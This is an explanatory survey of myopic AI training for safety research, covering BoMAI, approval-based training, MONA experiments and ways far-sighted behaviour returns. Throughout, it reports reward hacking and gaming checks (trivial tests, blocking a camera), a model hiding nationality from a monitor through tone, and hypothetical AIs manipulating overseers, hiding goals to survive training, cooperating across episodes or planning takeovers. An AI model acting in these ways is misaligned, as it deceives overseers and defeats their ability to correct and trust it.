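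In the other variant, the operator makes a forecast instead of giving a reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to what happens. If the event occurs, a forecast of 90% scores −0.11, one of 50% scores −0.69 and one of 10% scores −2.30, so BoMAI does best by helping the operator predict well. Cohen had described an earlier form of this idea in the forum thread and noted that such an agent might answer a question about curing cancer with a lesson in economics, if the operator's knowledge had more gaps there.

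This score depends on events after the episode, so the agent's objective is no longer confined to the episode. Cohen and colleagues have BoMAI predict the record of outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect that record, which removes any reason to manipulate those events. The agent would still benefit from having a better forecaster as its operator, and without the box, they write, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with one.

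## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

BoMAI does its own planning, up to the end of the episode. Another approach shortens the agent's horizon to a single step and relies on an *overseer*, a person or another program, for foresight. The agent maximizes only its next reward, but that reward includes the overseer's *approval*, a judgement of how much the action will help in the long run.

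Far-sighted approval can recover the performance lost in the 20-step project from the section on capability. Routine work earned 0.1 per step, while the project earned nothing for 20 steps and then 0.9 per step. A one-step agent never starts the project. But if the overseer adds 0.2 to the reward for each of the 20 preparatory steps, the agent prefers every one of them to routine work and completes the project. The overseer adds no such reward for steps toward a takeover that would be rewarded after 100 steps. The agent starts the takeover only if the first step immediately earns more than the alternatives, no matter how large the later reward is.

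Approval can also deter acts that cause harm much later. In an earlier example, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ could gain 0.1 immediately from an act that led to a failure 50 steps later, and only a penalty above 19 at the time of the failure would deter the act. An overseer who foresees the failure can deter a one-step agent by subtracting slightly more than 0.1 from its reward when it acts.

### The burden on the overseer

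*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* described two existing families of algorithms that work this way. TAMER trains an agent to take the action it expects to get the best feedback from a person at the next step. COACH uses feedback on how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. With either method, someone who can't do a backflip could teach an agent to do one by rewarding the right movements. Such an agent might also be less prone to problems like resisting shutdown, which may take several steps to benefit the agent.

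The drawback is that the person has to do the *credit assignment*, working out which actions lead to a good result. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a go program from wins and losses alone, because the algorithm works out which moves helped. A program trained on approval needs a teacher who can recognise a good move before the game is over. The paper concluded that this limits the agent's ingenuity and leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

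The paper itself proposed learning a reward function from people's feedback and letting a far-sighted agent maximize it. This approach leaves credit assignment to the agent and assumes that people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. The paper still suggested that short-sighted agents might be good enough for tasks where people can easily tell which steps help.

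### Ngo and Shah on errors in approval

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on approval had a large disadvantage and no clear safety benefit. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, needed only a rule for deciding who had won. Ngo thought the program would have arrived years or decades later if they had needed to understand the merits of each move.

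His argument about safety starts from an equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. Now define a reward function

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

A far-sighted agent that maximizes $R$ chooses the same actions as a one-step agent that maximizes $M$. For example, if $\gamma=0.9$ and an action with an approval of 0.8 leads to a state where the best available approval is 0.9, the action's reward under $R$ is $0.8-0.81=-0.01$. The far-sighted agent adds the 0.81 it expects from later steps, which gives 0.8 again. Conversely, if an overseer's approval accurately reflects long-run value under a badly chosen reward function, the one-step agent behaves just as badly as a far-sighted agent with that reward function.

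Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted the equivalence but thought it missed the main advantage of approval. In his view, a small error in a reward function can give an agent a reason to cause a catastrophe, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. Most simple reward functions make power useful, but an overseer who sees the agent trying to take over the world can disapprove of that step. Shah gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to go in circles instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each action wouldn't have approved of.

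Ngo replied that a person who noticed the problem could just as well have lowered the reward. He also gave an example of how approval could fail, in which an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and the overseer judges each paragraph by the book it will lead to. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda in favour of AI, an overseer who predicts it in detail may be persuaded and approve of the opening. An overseer who can't predict that much detail is harder to manipulate, but also can't tell, for example, which nuts and bolts a rocket will need months later. Ngo therefore suspected that approval good enough to train a highly capable agent would also be open to manipulation.

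The size of the errors doesn't by itself favour approval over reward. If every value of a reward function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, a far-sighted agent that maximizes it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of discounted total reward. The same limit applies to a one-step agent that maximizes approval, if every approval is within $\varepsilon$ of the action's true long-run value. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 0.2 in both cases.

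A large, isolated error affects a far-sighted agent's behavior in more states than a one-step agent's. Suppose a fault in the reward function gives a reward of 1,000 in a state 10 steps away, while ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the faulty reward is worth 349 now and ordinary rewards are worth at most 10 in total, so a far-sighted agent heads for the faulty state. If the same fault is in the approval, a one-step agent exploits it only if it happens to reach that state. Ngo accepted a similar difference for tampering but doubted that agents would often stumble on a way to tamper during training.

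This advantage disappears if the overseer is wrong about the outcome. An overseer who mistakenly believes that the faulty state is excellent will approve of all ten steps towards it. Shah's claim is convincing for isolated mistakes, but not for a false belief that affects many judgements. He expected such beliefs to be less of a problem because the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. Ngo and Shah agreed that short-sighted training does not necessarily produce short-sighted reasoning.

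### The MONA update rule

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, later turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired plan that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient on its own.

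Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that chooses, in each state $s_i$,

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T-i}\gamma^{k}\,r_{i+k}\Big]\Big)$$

where $r_{i+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $T$ is the last step of the episode. MONA replaces this with

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective leaves out the expected sum of later rewards. In practice, the method collects complete episodes, cuts them into single steps and applies a standard learning algorithm to each step separately, so a reward at step 10 does not reinforce the earlier actions that led to it.

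Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would recover all the lost performance. If $r^A$ equals the value that an optimal policy would obtain after the action, the one-step agent's policy is also optimal. If $r^A$ instead equals the value that an expert's policy would obtain, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step it can choose a better action than the expert would, which an agent that only imitated the expert could not do.

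They also compare the agents' incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate reward, the current approval and the immediate result of its action. It may therefore try to make the overseer overrate its current action, but it gains nothing from setting up high approval for later actions.

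### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where ordinary reinforcement learning could lead to multi-step reward hacking. In their main comparisons, both kinds of agent received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

In one setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500, with ten random seeds for each method.

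After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, one agent's tests all used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so its code could pass by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agents earned less reward because their own tests were more demanding, but their code did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

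In the second setting, the model summarized a fictional loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always correct, while decisions based on income and expenses were correct only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

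The ordinary agents scored above this limit with almost no penalty from the monitor. They conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English. Switching the nationality labels made these agents do much worse but made no difference to the MONA agents, which scored about 0.4.

This is good evidence that a later reward can teach a model to hide information in an earlier step, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it only through tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

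### Blocking the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that optimizes reward over the whole episode gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to finish.

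The approval came from the value of a policy that pushes in one box as intended. With this approval, a one-step agent behaved as the designers wanted, while agents that optimized over longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons. Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

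In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. This matches the threshold model, in which a slower takeover allows a longer safe horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers of a real system wouldn't know how complicated the easiest hack was, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

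Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final results from the data they released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always hacked, and MONA training replaced this with the intended behaviour, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

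### From trained models to ideal maximizers

MONA removes an exact maximizer's incentive to set up later rewards. This follows from the update rule, which leaves those rewards out, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The main Camera Dropbox agents come close to being exact maximizers. Like AIμ, they know their environment, and they calculate the best actions for their horizon exactly. Their results therefore apply to any exact maximizer in the same grid.

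The language-model tests show that a standard learning algorithm can find multi-step hacks in a limited amount of training, and that removing the influence of later rewards can prevent these hacks. An ideal maximizer might still be unsafe with the same feedback, because it would also consider actions that these models never tried. Both tasks also have only two steps, so the tests compare one-step and two-step horizons and don't cover planning over hundreds of steps.

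An ideal one-step agent would still use Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the tampered reward arrives immediately. In the tests, the agents could not alter the program that scored them.

MONA doesn't address this kind of *single-step reward hacking*, and a mild form of it appeared in the programming task, where some agents wrote code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in *MONA*, a forum post about the paper, that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous because one action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and has less effect on the world. This argument is reasonable for a limited agent but less reassuring for an ideal one, which might find a single message that persuades its overseer to approve of anything.

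### Approval based on outcomes

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by waiting to see what they lead to. Shah suggested this in his discussion with Ngo, as a way to reduce how much the overseer has to predict. Ngo objected that it would restore the incentive for multi-step manipulation, because the overseer would then reward every step that led to a misleading result.

Results from the loan task later supported Ngo's objection. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval for each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, the copy responded to the tone, and the hack returned even though the agent still optimized only one step. The table lists six ways to form an approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

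| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer has to understand why the action helps |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
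| Finishes the task itself, in a simulation or in reality | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right choice, but predictions can also mislead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give shopping advice. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. Models trained on simulated immediate ratings learned to falsely claim that products had the features a customer needed.

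Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome of the purchase and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In a study with 200 people, they compared models trained this way with models trained on immediate ratings. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. The average score was −0.16 for models trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 for models trained with simulated outcomes. People regretted 64% of their decisions with the first group of models and 23% with the second. Yet their satisfaction just after choosing was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

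Farquhar and colleagues reply that this method prevents a single-step hack but is vulnerable to multi-step ones. The two sets of results are compatible, because the experiments differ in whether the outcome was a good measure of success. In the shop, customers could check whether the product met their needs. In the loan task, the outcome reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the designers didn't want. Judging outcomes therefore works better when people can recognise a good outcome, and judging steps works better when they can't but still understand the steps. Neither method is enough if an agent can both disguise outcomes and make bad steps look good.

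Another practical problem is that an overseer may have to learn from examples what to approve. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by replacing the exact approval with programs that estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and mostly used a single random seed. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result leaves open whether learned approval is safe.

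### Performance and the length of the horizon

MONA agents should earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, because they don't maximize total reward. In the programming task, this loss was harmless because the reward was faulty, and the MONA agents wrote better code. In the loan task, they scored about 0.4 instead of nearly 1 because they ignored nationality, as the designers wanted.

When the reward is accurate, MONA can reduce performance by discouraging good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They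 proposed it for future systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate.

A designer can also compromise by having the agent count the rewards of the next $M$ steps and letting approval cover what comes after. A larger $M$ usually improves performance and leaves more room for multi-step hacks, as in Camera Dropbox, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that neither effect is guaranteed. In their example, an agent chooses once between an upper path with a total reward of 91 and a lower path with a total of −91. The following rewards produce these totals.

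| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

A one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path, which gives a total reward of 91. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which gives −91. A three-step agent compares the full totals and takes the upper path again.

This is compatible with the earlier bound of $\gamma^h$ on the loss from a short horizon, because lengthening the horizon lowers the maximum loss but can still increase the actual loss. Only an agent that counts every reward is certain to choose the path with the highest total.

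For a similar reason, an $M$-step agent may carry out a hack that takes more than $M$ steps. If the preparation happens to earn a good reward, the agent may complete it for that reward alone, and the rest of the hack may then fall within its horizon. The agent in the *AIXIjs* maze did something similar when its search for reward brought it within six steps of the tile that let it alter its sensors.

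Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because they expect few long, harmful sequences of actions to succeed without planning. This is convincing when the preparation has no other use, but less so when the preparation, such as gaining access to more computers, also helps with ordinary work, because an overseer may have good reason to approve of each step.

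The designer must also decide how much the agent can do in one step. A step could be a single reply in a conversation or a week of independent work, and a week might be long enough for an entire hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps safely below the size at which the agent could cause unacceptable harm in a single step. Like the safe horizon in the threshold model, this limit shrinks as the agent gets faster.

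## How long-range behaviour can return in a short-sighted agent

BoMAI and MONA both limit how far ahead the agent cares about reward, and their safety arguments assume that this limit holds. Long-range behaviour can still return in at least six ways. Some affect ideal agents such as AIXI, while others affect only trained systems, which may learn something other than what their designers intended.

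| What happens | Assumption that fails | Does it affect an ideal agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prolongs the period it cares about | The agent can't influence when the period ends | Only if an event in its environment ends the period |
| The agent doesn't know which steps count | The agent knows where it is in time | Yes, unless its formula and history settle the question |
| Steps or copies cooperate | Each step considers only what its own action causes | Not AIXI, unless it has false beliefs or someone pays it now |
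| Training selects over longer periods | Only short-term reward shapes the agent | No |
| Short-term training produces a long-term goal | The agent's goal has the same time limit as its training | No |
| The agent builds a far-sighted helper | Limiting the agent's horizon limits what it builds | Yes |

### Stopping the clock

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes an agent that maximizes its reward over the next hour, with a clock that signals when time is up. Suppose the agent could break the clock in an hour and a half, so that the signal never came. The one-hour limit would then have a safety margin of only 30 minutes, even if taking over the world required years. Cohen concludes that designers should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, not how long it would need to take over the world.

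In the threshold model, the ability to prolong a short episode can make a takeover far more rewarding than honest work. If honest work earns 0.9 per step, and a takeover earns nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that, the takeover is worthwhile only in episodes longer than 1,000 steps. An agent in a 500-step episode would therefore do better to work honestly, earning 450. But if it can prolong the episode to 10,000 steps by giving up 50 steps of reward to block the end signal, it can earn 9,850 by doing so and then taking over.

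An ideal agent would gain by blocking the signal that ends its episode if it maximized all the reward it received before that signal, but not if it counted reward over a fixed number of steps. The formula for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime adds up rewards until step $m$, and nothing in the environment can add another term. BoMAI's episodes also have a fixed number of steps, provided nobody has tampered with the counter.

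Many training environments end an episode when some event occurs, which puts trained agents in the second position. In Camera Dropbox, for example, the agents that blocked the camera were prolonging their own episode.

The period an agent cares about can also lengthen if later events can still change the reward for that period. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) mentions an AI that wants reward only for its present work but doesn't mind how late the reward arrives. Such an AI might help with a takeover because it expects a future AI to reward it retroactively. This is BoMAI's memory-cell problem, with a future AI in place of the operator. A designer therefore has to specify both which actions a reward is for and when it must arrive to count.

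### Not knowing which steps count

AIXI's history contains one action and one percept for each step, so AIXI always knows how many steps it has taken. If its lifetime is fixed, it also knows how many remain. An agent without a complete record has to estimate the time from what it observes. Even AIXI may be unsure of the date, since a step can last any length of time.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, illustrates the effect with a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 unit of reward now but takes away 10 units at every step after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about the current step and knows it is at step 500 presses the button. If it instead thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, it refrains, because it might suffer the loss itself. Its motive is entirely short-term, but if it is actually at step 500, refraining prevents the later losses.

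The post gives a similar example with two agents that play a game once. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1, so neither can do better by cooperating. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before scoring them. If only one defects, each agent now expects 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 1 and mutual defection −1, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

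An agent may also be unsure how long its episode is. *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation or transcript. According to Redwood Research, an AI that expects its reward after one small task is unlikely to have time for a takeover, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode may have enough.

Suppose an agent thinks its episode might last either 500 steps or 10,000. As before, honest work earns 0.9 per step and the takeover needs 100 steps. If the agent can start the takeover only at step 1, then compared with honest work it loses 50 units in the short episode and gains 900 in the long one, so it makes the attempt if it gives the long episode a probability above about 5.3%. If it can start at any time and gives the long episode a probability below 50%, it does better to work honestly for 500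 steps and take over only if the episode continues, so a test that ended at step 500 would show only honest work.

Long-range behaviour can return even in an ideal agent if its objective covers the whole episode and it doesn't know when the episode ends. A designer can prevent this by fixing the number of steps the objective covers. But the agent may still not know whether it is in the real world or a simulation. *Fitness-Seekers* notes the speculative possibility, which it credits to Carlsmith, that a short-sighted AI might believe a future AI is simulating it and rewarding it for supporting a takeover.

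With rewards capped at 1, the agent's belief that it is in a simulation has to be fairly strong. Suppose helping earns 1 in a simulation and 0 in reality, while honest work earns 0 in a simulation and 0.9 in reality. The agent helps only if it gives the simulation a probability above 47%. The threshold is much lower if the agent loses little real reward by helping. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that planning with only the most probable world-model, as BoMAI does, wouldn't prevent this if that model were a simulation.

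Designers can also use such uncertainty. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies an AI that can't tell whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty may lead a misaligned AI to reveal itself during a test, or to behave well in a real task in case that task is a test.

### Cooperation between steps

In the main example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives the agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that presses it in every episode gets −9 in each episode after the first, while one that never presses it gets 0. The agent would do better in every later episode under an agreement not to press, but if it cares only about the current episode, it has no obvious reason to keep that agreement.

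Whether the agent refrains from pressing depends on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to evaluate its options. Under causal decision theory, which BoMAI follows, the agent considers only the effects of its action, so pressing always earns 1 more than refraining. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its action would be evidence for. If the previous episode's agent reasoned the same way, refraining now is evidence that the previous agent refrained too.

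Let $a$ be the probability that the previous agent pressed the button if this one presses it, and $b$ the probability that it did if this one refrains. An evidential reasoner refrains when

$$1-10a<-10b,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad a-b>0.1$$

Even a weak correlation is therefore enough. Cooperation based on the expectation that similar reasoners will choose alike is called *superrationality*.

Another example from the post has two buttons. STOP gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives it −1 but gives the previous episode's agent 10. An agent that already exists seems better off pressing STOP, but it might defer if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. An agent using *updateless* decision theory might defer even without this suspicion, because the theory picks the policy that would have looked best before the agent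 learned anything about its situation.

Neither of these reasons would lead AIXI to cooperate with its past self. It remembers its earlier actions, so its present choice gives it no new evidence about them. Its world-models also take its actions as inputs, so considering an action doesn't make one world-model more probable than another.

Agents can also cooperate through ordinary trade, which requires no unusual decision theory. *Non-myopia stories*, a survey of ways an AI might come to care about later episodes, describes a hypothetical AI that cares only about the stamps it collects today. Someone offers it stamps now in exchange for a guaranteed payment tomorrow. The AI will accept if it can arrange the payment today, and an ideal one-step agent would do the same for an immediate reward. A far-sighted person or machine could therefore hire a short-sighted agent to carry out one step of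 a long plan.

The main reply to superrational cooperation, from a later Redwood Research post (2026), is that training would remove it, because an AI that cooperated across episodes on evidential grounds would give up reward in the current episode. An AI that seeks reward in its own episode would therefore probably follow causal decision theory. *Non-myopia stories* agrees that training works against such cooperation, but notes that it can't correct an agent once training ends and might even reinforce cooperation that raises current reward.

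*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests designing a "dumb decision theory" to keep long-range behaviour from returning. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself, never doubt who or where it was, and never build an agent with a different decision theory. Causal decision theory doesn't meet the last condition, because an agent that follows it can sometimes gain by turning itself into one that cooperates. However, an agent that counts only the current step gains nothing from changes that affect only its later choices, so this weakness matters less as the agent's horizon gets shorter.

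### Training that selects over longer periods

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether training could teach short-sighted learners to sacrifice present reward. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data a system receives that the system's own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict clicks better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist.

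In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step and reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent with $\gamma=0$ should therefore always defect, which is the behaviour the researchers want here. If it cooperates, the longer-term incentive is affecting it.

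Agents trained by a standard method with $\gamma=0$ almost always passed the test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's learning rule still ignored all later rewards.

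One cause is that the copying procedure in population-based training compares agents' rewards over a longer period than the learning rule does. When the researchers replaced that procedure with one that maximized total reward over $T$ steps, agents cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even at $T=1$, so there had to be another cause. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5, because it faces its own earlier defection, while an agent that keeps cooperating earns 0. Selecting agents by their latest reward can therefore favour those that have been cooperating for some time.

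The same correlation can mislead an agent that learns without any copying. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here kept an average of the rewards that followed each action. The agent chose the action with the higher average and acted at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and this could persist in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Most of its defections followed other defections and most of its cooperation followed cooperation, so the two averages stayed close, at about −0.07. The agents always learned to defect unless they were given a special starting point, which included an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting.

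The supervised-learning test had a similar result. A system had to predict two random numbers whose average was 0. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, its current error rose, but the other number became easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training did not lead the system to trade current accuracy for later accuracy, but population-based training often did.

These failures come from training, so they don't affect an ideal agent that knows its environment. AIμ with $\gamma=0$ would always defect. AIXI could still make a related mistake if it had only ever cooperated. Its history would fit a false rule under which cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns −0.5, regardless of its previous action. If it considered only this rule and the true one, and gave the false one more than half the weight, it would keep cooperating and never discover the error, even though a single defection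 after cooperating would refute the false rule.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, a remedy that moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits whichever agent arrives next, so the copying procedure no longer favours cooperators. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and all the Q-learning agents passed. But with only 10 agents and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

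Context swapping didn't work in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. In this simulation, showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training with 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the environment diverged, so a recommender that suited one user population no longer suited another.

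The simulation was built to let recommendations change users, so it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is on real platforms. The prisoner's dilemma is better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that setting $\gamma=0$ in the learning rule doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. *Non-myopia stories* adds that engineers who adjust a training setup and keep the best-performing versions also select over longer periods, though perhaps too weakly to matter.

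### Long-term goals from short-term training

Short-term reward can depend on long-term forecasts. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that adds features to a program. A reviewer scores each feature straight away, based on how many users it will probably attract. To score well, the AI may learn to predict user growth and choose features accordingly. It would then be planning for results far beyond the end of its episode.

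An ideal one-step agent would make the same forecasts, but only to predict the reviewer's score. It would mislead the reviewer to get a higher score, even if this reduced the number of users. A trained agent might instead come to care about user growth itself. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* makes a similar point about an AI whose overseers reward actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the overseers judge well enough, the AI that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit.

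*Non-myopia stories* suggests other ways training could produce a long-term goal. "Collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", so a learning process that favours simple goals may leave out the time limit. A language model may also imitate a far-sighted person and pursue that person's plans.

The post credits the most troubling possibility to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. In it, an AI has learned to value only blue stamps, although training rewards stamps of any colour. If the AI cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and gets a lower reward. If it cares about blue stamps in the distant future, it may collect every colour during training so that training doesn't change its goal. The far-sighted version gets more reward now, so short-term training could favour it.

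Training penalizes sacrifices of present reward, but this doesn't discourage far-sightedness here because the far-sighted AI makes no such sacrifice. Training could also remove the problem by correcting the AI's goal, so the argument depends on this being harder than lengthening the AI's horizon. That is plausible for a complicated goal, but the post doesn't test it experimentally.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) examines whose reward a reward-seeking AI would value. Text about AI usually uses one name for all copies of a model, so an AI might learn to care about the reward of every copy. Training penalizes this only if helping other copies reduces the AI's reward in its own episode. The post describes training in which a model must honestly report, in a separate episode, how it cheated on an earlier task. A model that cared about later episodes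 might conceal the cheating to keep the method available, but it would then lose reward for the dishonest report.

According to the post, current training seems to include few such interactions between episodes, but they will probably become more common as AIs learn to work together. The resulting penalties could make an AI care only about its own episode, or teach it to hide its wider goal until training is over. The post's tentative estimate is that 55% of near-future reward-seeking AIs will care only about the current episode, 25% will care about later ones and hide it, and 20% will care about later ones without hiding it. These estimates are for trained systems. An ideal agent can't acquire a longer horizon this way, because its objective is part of its definition.

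Redwood Research also warns against simply training away visible, short-sighted reward-seeking. This might favour an *influence-seeker*, an AI that gives up current reward when that helps its way of thinking survive into deployment. Developers would then face a longer-term problem that they might miss.

### Far-sighted helpers

A short-sighted agent may also do its task best by building something that keeps running after the task is over. Suppose an agent counts only the reward from the next 10 steps and earns 0.3 per step by working alone, for a total of 3. It could instead spend 3 steps building a helper that earns it 0.9 per step for the other 7, for a total of 6.3, so it builds the helper. If adding an instruction to stop after step 10 would reduce its reward by even 0.01, the agent leaves the instruction out. If the instruction doesn't affect its reward, the agent is indifferent to including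 it.

This problem affects even an ideal agent. Such an agent has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need help with thinking, but it can take only one action per step, while helpers can act in many places at once. A limited agent also has reason to use helpers because they might plan better than it does.

The agent has no specific incentive to make its helper far-sighted, however. A far-sighted helper might spend the first 10 steps preparing for later ones, which would bring the agent no reward. An ideal agent would prefer a helper that maximized reward within those 10 steps, and would choose a far-sighted one only if it was easier to build or just as productive early on. The danger therefore depends on how easy each design is to build, and is greater if the agent can start an existing long-term planner with a single command than if it has to write one. BoMAI's sealed room offers the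 same protection against outside helpers as against other outside plans.

### Goals about outputs

Hubinger thinks giving the agent a goal about its output, instead of the output's consequences, would solve several of these problems. His example, from a debate under the forum post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, is an agent that tries to produce the same answer as HCH, an idealized group in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent may have to reason about distant events to work out what the group would say, but it doesn't choose its answer to bring those events about.

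Even at $\gamma=0$, a reward maximizer is pursuing a consequence of its action, because the reward arrives after the action. It will tamper with the reward if it can do so immediately. Scoring actions directly is not enough to prevent long-range behaviour, since perfect approval makes even MONA's one-step agent act like a far-sighted one. The score must also be independent of the action's consequences.

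Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that any useful plan for a large project must have carefully chosen effects over hours or days. He thought the work itself requires looking ahead, whatever the system's internal goal. Another participant in the debate, arguing on his behalf, added that a good enough imitation of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too. Hubinger agreed, but said designers should choose to imitate a process that wouldn't deceive people. They would need the imitation because running the process itself would be far too slow.

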